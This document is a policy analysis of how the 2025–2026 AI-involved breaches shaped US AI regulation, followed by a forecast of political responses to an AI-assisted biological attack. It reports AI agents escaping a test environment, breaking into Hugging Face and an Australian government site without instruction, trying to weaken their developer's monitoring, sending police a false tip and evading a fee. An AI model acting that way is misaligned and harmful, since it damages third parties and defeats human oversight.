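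## Measuring what the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 did to the agenda

AI systems took part in several computer break-ins in 2025 and 2026. These did much less harm than Chernobyl or the 2008 financial crisis, but because they involved AI, they provide a small test of whether incidents that people blame on AI put AI regulation on the agenda. The evidence is mostly American because the AI companies involved are American and one breach, in July 2026, drew responses from Congress, state officials and the White House.

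### What had put AI on the agenda before

Before 2021, harm done by AI had little to do with the US government's interest in it. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 federal AI policy documents published between 2016 and 2020. He coded the problems and remedies they contained and the events and statistics that officials cited as reasons to act. The overwhelming majority of those events and statistics were about economic benefits or competition with other countries.

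Officials also wrote a lot about ethics in these documents, perhaps more than in any earlier technology policy. But they often made general statements about ethics without proposing a specific measure, and they tended to justify the measures they did propose on economic grounds, arguing for instance that more consumers would use AI if it were trustworthy. Agencies write strategies partly to promote investment, so these documents may understate how much members of Congress worried about harm.

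ChatGPT's release in November 2022 opened a policy window without a disaster. The release was sudden, and officials learned of it at about the same time as the public. It fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event only if the chatbot's abilities count as a sign of greater harm to come.

In the United States, the window led to an executive order and several reports. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and his administration asked Congress to legislate. In 2024, a Senate working group set up by then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards. Little came of this, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after he returned to office. A House task force also published a report in 2024. WYSO's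 *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reports that leaders of both parties showed little interest in this and later efforts.

The EU adopted binding rules in the same period because it already had a bill, the AI Act, to which legislators could add duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing.

### Incidents that drew little response

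In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate most of the work in several successful intrusions. The report made front pages. According to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 newsletter article, Washington did no more than hold one congressional hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.

*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that month, Congress added provisions on military and intelligence uses of AI to the annual defence act, and a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on children's online safety. None of these was an obvious response to the espionage report, and the order on state laws was meant to reduce regulation.

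Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. Even so, Digital Spirits found little reaction from policymakers or the press.

Two later warnings got even less attention. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had escaped a restricted test environment. In July, a security company reported what it believed was the first ransomware attacker to run entirely on AI. The newsletter chose all these cases to show that officials had missed earlier warnings, so it may have overlooked some reactions, especially in Mexico.

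### The breach that drew many responses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Anthropic then checked its own records and disclosed three similar incidents.

The table gives the main American responses. The last column shows which of them had begun before the breach.

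| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | None unless they become law | FRONTIER Act: yes. Kill Switch Act: unclear |
| 3 August | Leaders of a House subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing | A request | No |
| 3 August | Fifteen Republican state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records | A demand, with no court order behind it | No |
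| Early August | The White House completes a plan to review some models' hacking abilities before release | Voluntary | Yes |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI | None by itself | No |
| 9 September | California enacts two laws on AI evaluators and auditors | Binding | Yes |
| 12–28 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise slower development; OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and shelves a new one | Voluntary | No |
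| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary | No |
| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sends subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Compulsory | The inquiry, yes |
| 16 October | Three federal agencies publish ten practices for handling incidents | Voluntary | Unclear |

Only the California laws and the FTC's subpoenas had immediate legal force, and work on both had begun before the breach became public. California legislators had introduced the two bills in early 2025, though the breach may have helped them in their final stages. One law sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom also signed bills on child safety, data centres and AI in the workplace that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Illinois's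 AI bill, SB 315, was also under way before July.

The FTC's inquiry into AI companies began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, according to Axios, but the incidents probably changed what the FTC asked about. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the subpoenas demanded documents on recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

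The White House's review plan followed an executive order of 2 June, so the breach cannot have caused it. The plan covers only closed models that meet a classified threshold for hacking ability. Companies would give the government up to 30 days of access to these models before release, but would not need permission to release them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration did not publish the plan, and that more than 50 public interest groups urged Congress to investigate the breach.

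The White House accord is better evidence that events changed the administration's behaviour. Earlier in September, Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". On 29 September, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an agreement on internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Nobody can enforce it in court. The nuclear industry also accepted more inspection without an international treaty after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but a federal regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time.

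The companies' pauses cost them more than the accord did, at least in the short term. Lau and colleagues note that four customers also filed a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A company that wants to slow down may therefore be legally safer if the law requires it to.

Florida also asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, an order that would be binding if granted. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October, but Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that their claims concern whether the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Without further evidence, these suits should not count as responses to the breach.

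Outside the United States, 20 governments and the EU adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. Frontier models are the most advanced ones. The call suggests that concern had spread beyond Washington, but it is much weaker than a treaty.

### Why Congress had not acted by mid-September

The most detailed of the many AI bills in Congress was the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require audits of large AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The sponsors had published a draft by 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state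 laws* (2026) shows, so it was an existing proposal that needed a political opportunity to advance.

Other bills responded more directly to the incidents. On 9 September, two House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, citing the Hugging Face breach as a reason for it. The bill would direct a federal standards agency to develop ways to track and control AI agents. A Senate draft would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

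A count of these bills would make the breach look more influential than it was. On 15 September, three AI bills in the Senate had no date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The next day John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have required advanced models to have an emergency off switch controlled by the companies. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the requirement might extend to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead (Anews, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

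The House had only the week of 14 September left before breaking until after the November election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window before the election "essentially shut". Democrats also had reason to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber from January.

Congress still found time that month for a related bill, on who pays for the power that data centres use. The House passed it 417 to 3. It would only have required state regulators to consider new standards. Senate Democrats called it toothless and blocked it, with 57 votes in favour of the 60 it needed, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The shortage of time was therefore a greater obstacle for bills that members still disagreed about.

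Supporters of regulation disagreed mainly over pre-emption, or whether a federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years. Many Republicans wanted this so that companies would not face 50 sets of rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the provision made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Someone in her position could reasonably prefer no federal law to a weak one, even after an alarming incident.

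Rivalry with China gave opponents a reason to reject any strong rule. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and warned that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead. Few of the bills would have imposed a moratorium, so this was a weak argument against rules on testing or incident reports. It was still effective because the Speaker largely controls what the House votes on.

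Trump's opposition was probably the greatest obstacle. He wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Republican leaders in Congress were unlikely to force a vote on a bill he would veto, particularly just before an election.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In April 2026, three months before the breach, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) criticised the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control, and would require developers to hand over detailed information before releasing a model. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill could lead the government to nationalise models it considered dangerous.

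In September, the two senators used the incidents to argue for a vote. In a letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the threat to computer systems (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This fits Kingdon's theory, because the senators were attaching an old proposal to a new problem. They did not get a vote before the election.

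At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley called for a different remedy, laws that would make companies liable when they recklessly design agents that do damage, and users liable when they recklessly deploy them. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also wanted to make it easier to prosecute companies under existing hacking laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey from November, lists the resulting proposal as the AI Agent Accountability Act, sponsored by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy.

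Hawley and Blumenthal had more success with the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in April, before the July breach. Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long use of chatbots attended the meeting, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill addressed harm to sympathetic victims and had an obvious target, whereas most people have never heard of Hugging Face. It still had to wait for a vote of the full Senate.

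### From October to December

The incidents continued. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into an Australian government website and, in separate work, had tried to weaken the company's monitoring. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia and avoided a fee for voter data in Georgia.

The administration again chose voluntary measures. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. In October, the force called on companies to disclose incidents immediately. A week later, federal agencies published ten practices for companies, including limiting what AI agents can reach and keeping monitoring systems out of the agents' control.

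Congress had already lost its best chance of a quick bipartisan bill by late September, when Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had failed to agree on one. Cruz said any committee action would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

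New proposals kept coming. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported that three Senate Democrats had introduced a bill on managing AI risks. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

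The election on 3 November changed the politics much more than the law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. An exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres, so many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than rogue agents.

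After the election, Congress's work on AI was mostly about data centres and chips. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a construction permitting bill that also dealt with data centres' energy costs. Chips came up because the New York Times had, on 29 October, linked the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most advanced AI chips, to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. In November, members of both parties tried to use the annual defence bill to tighten limits on chip exports, and Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the idea. Congress had not settled the final text by the start of December.

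Within weeks of the chip scandal, both party leaders backed export bills, support that no AI safety bill had won since July. Several export bills were ready and could pass through the defence bill. Rivalry with China also helped them, although it had been an argument against rules on AI developers. The same security concern can therefore help one AI bill and hurt another, so an analyst should ask which rule an incident supports.

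Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress still had no comprehensive AI law by 2 December. So it had not enacted the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, which suggests that the pre-election break was not the only obstacle. The evidence is weak, though, because the session had been going for only a few weeks and Democrats could expect a better deal in January.

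Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act for the new Congress. An outline she released on 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The changes might win over Democrats who disliked the original bill, but Obernolte had not agreed to them, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

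That could make the bill harder to pass. Even if all 56 Democratic senators supported it, it would normally need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republicans in the Senate and, based on the November results, 31 in the House. The election made hearings and investigations much more likely, but a binding law would still need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

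### Why the July breach broke through

One explanation is that the July breach made a better story. In the espionage campaign and the Mexican intrusions, people had used AI to attack someone. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents attacked an outside company without being told to, which sounded like science fiction. The developer also had no criminal or foreign government to blame. But in April, Claude Mythos Preview had also escaped a test without being told to, and almost nobody outside the field reacted.

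Digital Spirits suggests that who publicized an incident may have mattered as much as what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly stressed that the July incidents were serious, whereas smaller security firms supplied most of the details of the Mexican intrusions. Anthropic had described the April escape deep in a 244-page document. The espionage campaign does not fit this explanation well, because Anthropic announced it prominently and it still had little effect.

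| Incident | AI acted without an attacker's orders | AI company publicised it prominently | Many official responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | No | Yes | No |
| Mexican agencies | No | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview's escape | Yes | No | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pattern fits the idea that an incident needs both a striking story and a prominent messenger. Four cases are too few to establish this, especially since the breach also differed from the others in other ways. Its victim was an American company, unlike those of the Mexican intrusions, and according to the newsletter, OpenAI's model showed a more serious hacking ability than the models in Anthropic's three incidents.

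It was also the last of the four, so the accumulation of incidents explains the pattern equally well. Research on other disasters suggests that a series has more effect than a single event, and the letters offer some support for this. The attorneys general cited earlier "red flags" inside OpenAI, and Hawley and Blumenthal wrote about incidents in the plural. If accumulation were the whole explanation, the October incidents should have drawn an even stronger response. They drew only a call for disclosure and voluntary practices, but members of Congress were away campaigning, so October is a poor test of the explanation.

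The first reactions came before the warnings from inside the industry, so the warnings cannot explain them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The subcommittee and the attorneys general had written to OpenAI more than five weeks earlier. The warnings better explain the events of mid-September, when Solender found several new bipartisan efforts within a week of employees speaking out. The breach had already led to demands for information, and the warnings seem to have turned the discussion towards legislation.

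The two causes are hard to separate, because the breach may have prompted some of the warnings. An analyst could count the AI safety hearings and newly announced bills in the five weeks before Coxon's resignation and the five weeks after it, but would need to adjust for the summer and election recesses. Under Birkland's usual two-year measure, the size of the breach's effect on the agenda can't be known until July 2028.

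## Forecasting the response to an AI-assisted biological attack

A deadly biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help would put much more pressure on legislators than the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which killed nobody. Such an attack has no clear precedent, so a forecast has to start from attacks that did not involve AI. An analyst can then estimate how likely AI's role is to become public, what lawmakers would regulate, how quickly they would act, and how long the rules would last.

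### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to the Justice Department. Health officials announced the first case on 4 October, and Congress passed new laws long before anyone knew who had sent the letters.

| Date | Event | Time since the first announced case |
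|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2001 | President Bush signs the Patriot Act, which limits who may possess listed pathogens and toxins | 3 weeks |
| 12 December 2001 | The House passes a bioterrorism bill, 418 to 2 | 10 weeks |
| 12 June 2002 | Bush signs the Bioterrorism Act | 8 months |
| 7 February 2003 | New rules on laboratories take effect | 16 months |
| August 2008 | The FBI names Bruce Ivins as the culprit | Almost 7 years |
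| February 2010 | The Justice Department closes the case | More than 8 years |

Congress was extending existing rules. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, an official history, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations had obtained a dangerous bacterium by mail order. In response, Congress ordered rules in 1996 on transfers of such material. The Patriot Act regulated possession for the first time and barred "restricted persons", including foreigners from certain countries, from possessing the material, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biosecurity After 2001*. The 2002 act then required laboratories to register what they held, according to the Department of Energy's *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002*.

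The FBI conducted more than 9,100 interviews and spent years investigating another scientist, whom the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) formally clears. Ivins, who worked at a US Army laboratory, died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right that he mailed the anthrax, the limits on foreigners would not have stopped the attack.

Naming him may still have affected later policy. Five months later, in January 2009, Bush ordered a review of laboratory security. President Obama issued another order in 2010, and a 2012 rule set physical and computer security standards for laboratories holding the most dangerous agents.

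Congress could pass a law after the anthrax letters before investigators identified a culprit, because everybody knew that the letters contained anthrax. But a victim's illness would not show that the attacker had used a chatbot. After an AI-assisted attack, Congress could pass a law on pathogens at once, but it would have little reason to pass one on AI until somebody reported that AI had been involved.

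### Separating the letters from 11 September

The anthrax letters arrived when Congress was already writing terrorism laws. House members introduced a version of the Patriot Act on 2 October 2001, two days before the first anthrax case became public. The act would almost certainly have passed without the letters, though they probably made its section on pathogens harder to oppose.

The Bioterrorism Act is better evidence of the letters' effect. *Bioterrorism*, a report for Congress (Redhead, Vogt and Tiemann 2002), lists ten early Senate bills on the subject. Senators introduced the first two on 3 and 4 October, just over three weeks after 11 September, and the other eight over the following five weeks. This timing suggests that the letters mattered a great deal, although bills take time to write and some of the eight may have been late responses to the hijackings.

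Preparation also mattered. Redhead and colleagues describe the Senate's main bill as building on a 2000 law about public health emergencies. By early December 2001, the bill had 74 cosponsors besides its sponsors, enough support to skip the committee stage. Congress also appropriated more than $3 billion for bioterrorism preparedness before finishing the new law.

The most likely explanation is that 11 September made Congress willing to act, and the letters led it to act on pathogens. Similarly, the 1996 rules were part of a terrorism act that Congress passed after the Oklahoma City bombing. An attack that killed five people in a year without other major attacks might have led Congress to do much less. A forecast for an isolated attack should therefore treat a response within three weeks as exceptional, and even eight months may be too short an estimate.

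### Japan after Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Police raided the group's buildings two days later. By 21 April, Japan had a law against making or possessing the gas and similar substances.

The government was more cautious about the group itself. A court ordered it dissolved as a religious corporation in October 1995, but in 1997 an official commission refused to ban it under an old law on subversive organisations. Parliament passed a law in 1999 that let the authorities keep such groups under surveillance.

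Aum had already killed people with the same gas in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, but Japan passed no comparable law in the nine months before the Tokyo attack. One possible reason is that police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. But the Matsumoto attack was also much smaller and took place far from the capital.

Japan quickly banned sarin after Aum Shinrikyo killed people with it in 1995. Aum had also attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s, but these failed, and Japan did not adopt general controls on who could hold dangerous pathogens until 2006. This precedent suggests that an AI-assisted biological attack would be more likely to lead to a law on pathogens than to one on AI.

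### Whether AI's part becomes public

The public would normally learn of AI's role within six months only if investigators identified the attacker, found evidence of AI use, and disclosed it. If the chances of these steps are 70, 80 and 90 percent, each assuming the previous step has happened, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50 percent.

The first number is the least certain. Police might identify an attacker within hours if he died at the scene or claimed responsibility. But the FBI took almost seven years to name Ivins, and an outbreak may not look like an attack at first. Redhead and colleagues point out that the effects of a biological attack can appear gradually, while an explosion causes visible casualties at once.

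If police do identify the attacker, they will probably find that he used AI for something. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* cites a Stanford study that found generative AI had reached 53 percent of the world's population within three years. As chatbots become as common as search engines, an attacker's use of one will be weaker evidence that AI contributed to the attack. If he ran an open-weight model, police might find no record that he used it.

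To protect a prosecution, officials might delay disclosing that an attacker used AI, though journalists could still find out. Commentators might also blame AI before anyone had evidence, because AI companies have warned about biological misuse for years. Such claims could start a debate in Congress, but a forecast needs a stricter test of AI involvement, such as a public statement by police or prosecutors that the attacker used AI for the attack.

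### Which target lawmakers would choose

Lawmakers would have at least five targets for regulation. The table ranks them by how likely each is to face new binding rules, not by how much good the rules would do.

| Rank | Target | Ready proposals | Organised opposition | Ease of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DNA synthesis firms | Bills in both chambers of Congress; an EU proposal | Weak, since major firms want a law | Fairly easy: the firms sell a physical product and can keep records |
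| 2 | Laboratories | Existing rules that governments could extend | Moderate, mostly from scientists | Fairly easy for known laboratories, hard for hidden ones |
| 3 | Border and surveillance policy | Existing powers that governments could widen | Moderate, mostly from civil liberties groups | Easy at a border, hard against a citizen acting alone |
| 4 | Frontier developers | Several American bills; an EU law already in force | Strong in the United States | Moderate: there are few companies, but their models are hard to assess |
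| 5 | Open-weight models | Few | Strong, from developers and researchers | Hard: nobody can recall copies |

DNA synthesis firms make genetic material to order. Many voluntarily screen orders by checking whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Screening costs money, which puts these firms at a disadvantage against competitors that don't do it.

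On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy (described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, and an institution that breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. It takes full effect in October 2027. Privately funded laboratories and private individuals are exempt, so the policy might never apply to an attacker who paid for his own materials.

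Congress already has bills that could close this gap. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, in January 2026. It would direct the commerce secretary to require screening by suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes screening duties, but the European Parliament and the Council must approve it.

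Support for compulsory screening of nucleic acid synthesis is unusually broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June asking Congress to require it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Several DNA manufacturers signed too. The AI companies may be sincerely worried, but the law would also cost them little and place the main burden on another industry. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, still lists congressional gridlock as an obstacle. She also suggests that an American law could extend screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States.

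American laboratories already face binding rules under the 2002 act, and the White House's July 2026 policy added limits on federally funded research. After an attack, Congress could apply similar limits to private research. EU law protects laboratory workers from biological agents but leaves most decisions about laboratory security to member states.

**Border and surveillance policy** would rank higher if the attacker came from abroad. An American president can already restrict entry by proclamation, and Congress passed a border security law in May 2002. European governments control their own intelligence services, although the EU's top court has repeatedly limited the general retention of phone and internet records.

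Frontier developers are the obvious target if people blame the chatbot. Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill by early December 2026. Among newer ideas, *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck 2026) proposes giving automated forecasters access to companies' code and research notes, then using their estimates of risks such as a biological disaster to trigger regulation. The proposal is an outline and would need much more work before Congress could pass it.

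The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. After an attack, EU officials could demand information from a developer or fine it without waiting for a new law. The most likely European response is therefore stricter enforcement, perhaps followed by an amendment to the Act.

Open-weight models are the least likely target of new regulation. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered some closed models' weights but exempted open ones. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025 and has encouraged American companies to publish open models. The EU AI Act excuses open models from some paperwork, but not from the duties that apply to the most capable systems. A ban on new releases would leave existing copies in circulation and would not bind developers in China. A ban would become more plausible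 if investigators could show that the attacker had removed an open model's safeguards.

### Speed and durability

The government would probably respond first with money and executive action, then with rules on DNA or laboratories, and last with rules on AI. Even a law that passes quickly can take a long time to change what companies do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants the Commerce Department to issue screening rules within a year after a law is enacted. If Congress passed a bill three months after an attack, the rules might arrive a year after that.

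Administrations often miss their own deadlines too. The November 2026 screening policy came 15 months late, although it did not require agreement in Congress. Officials would presumably hurry after an attack, but they would still have to decide which sequences to list and how to test the screening software.

Laws tend to last longer than executive policies. NIH's rules for American research grants still list the 2001 limits on who may possess dangerous pathogens, on a page titled *USA Patriot Act*. The White House replaced the 2024 policy on DNA screening after about two years, and a later president could replace the new one. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening practice to a series of reactive steps since 2002.

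An expiry date can matter more to a law's survival than how the law began. The Patriot Act's limits on pathogens had no expiry date, but one of its best-known surveillance powers did and lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. If an AI law passed hastily after an attack, opponents might accept it in exchange for an expiry date, and supporters would then need to win a second vote after public alarm had faded.

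### The case for a weak response

Congress might pass no significant rules for AI developers even if everyone knew that the attacker had used a chatbot. It could instead blame the attacker and raise the penalties for such attacks. If the attacker had links to a foreign group or government, much of the debate would be about retaliation. In the autumn of 2001, some officials and commentators suspected Iraq of involvement in the anthrax letters, and the United States was already at war in Afghanistan.

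The government would also want AI for defence. Officials could use it to look for early signs of an outbreak, design vaccines and search for the attacker's associates. The Trump administration already has a programme for this kind of scientific work, the Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, according to Nextgov. AI companies could argue that strict rules would slow the search for a treatment. That argument would be hard to answer during an outbreak, though a rule on testing future models need not interfere with emergency research.

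President Trump's opposition to binding AI rules is a further obstacle to regulation while he is in office. The Hugging Face breach did not overcome that opposition, but an attack that killed hundreds of people might.

### The case for an excessive response

The House passed the bill 418 to 2 one day after members introduced it, so few members can have studied it closely. Brickley's *New Antiterrorism Tenets Trouble Scientists* describes how quickly Congress added criminal penalties and laboratory controls.

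Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a University of Connecticut graduate student who faced prison and large fines for keeping samples he should have destroyed. Scientists feared that such cases would drive people out of useful research.

But many scientists accepted that some rules were necessary. MLO's *National security and the lab* reports that the American Society for Microbiology supported limits on possession, provided that hospital laboratories could still identify infections without registering in advance. In 2012, the government shortened the list of controlled agents and concentrated its strictest rules on the most dangerous ones. This suggests that the original list was too broad and that officials could correct it.

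The government could make a similar mistake with AI by requiring chatbots to refuse most questions about biology. Medical students and vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, but an attacker could still use an open model. The government could also make companies report large numbers of innocent users to the police. More careful drafting could avoid some of this harm. For example, ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office, says the July 2026 research policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

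The response could be too weak on AI and excessive in other areas. Congress might put heavy burdens on laboratories and widen surveillance but add almost no rules for AI developers. This seems more likely in the United States than an excessive AI law, given how much opposition each kind of rule faces.

### What existing forecasts cover

Most published forecasts estimate how likely a biological disaster is but don't predict the political response. The largest early study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 successful general forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They then estimated how that risk would change if AI reached certain capabilities or governments adopted certain safeguards.

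The median expert put the ordinary risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a research group, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus, and the median estimate rose to 1.25 percent. It fell back to 0.4 percent with closed model weights, stronger safeguards against misuse and compulsory DNA screening together. This supports acting on both AI and DNA screening, but it does not show how much of the reduction would come from a DNA screening law alone.

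A later survey gives a reason to doubt the fivefold increase. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) polled 77 forecasters, of whom 30 were generalists, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though AI had by then passed the virology test. The two surveys had different participants and defined a disaster differently, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Still, people may be poor at predicting how a test result will change their beliefs.

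The same forecasters predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27 percent of people with chatbots would complete the core tasks, but only about 5 percent did. After learning this, 65 of the forecasters estimated the outbreak risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues also found that estimates in the first survey varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005 to 1 percent.

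*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) models attacks by one person or a very small group. It multiplies the number of people with the necessary skills by the chances that they would try, escape detection and start an epidemic. It estimates a yearly risk of 0.15 percent, rising to 1.0 percent (90 percent range: 0.15 to 13 percent) if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

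These studies leave out smaller attacks that could still change the law. The anthrax letters killed only five people, and the imagined outbreak killed 300. Righetti assumes that about 20 percent of the attacks in his model would grow into an epidemic, which implies roughly four smaller attacks for every epidemic he counts. A political forecast should therefore use the probability of any AI-assisted attack, which is higher than the probability of a catastrophic epidemic.

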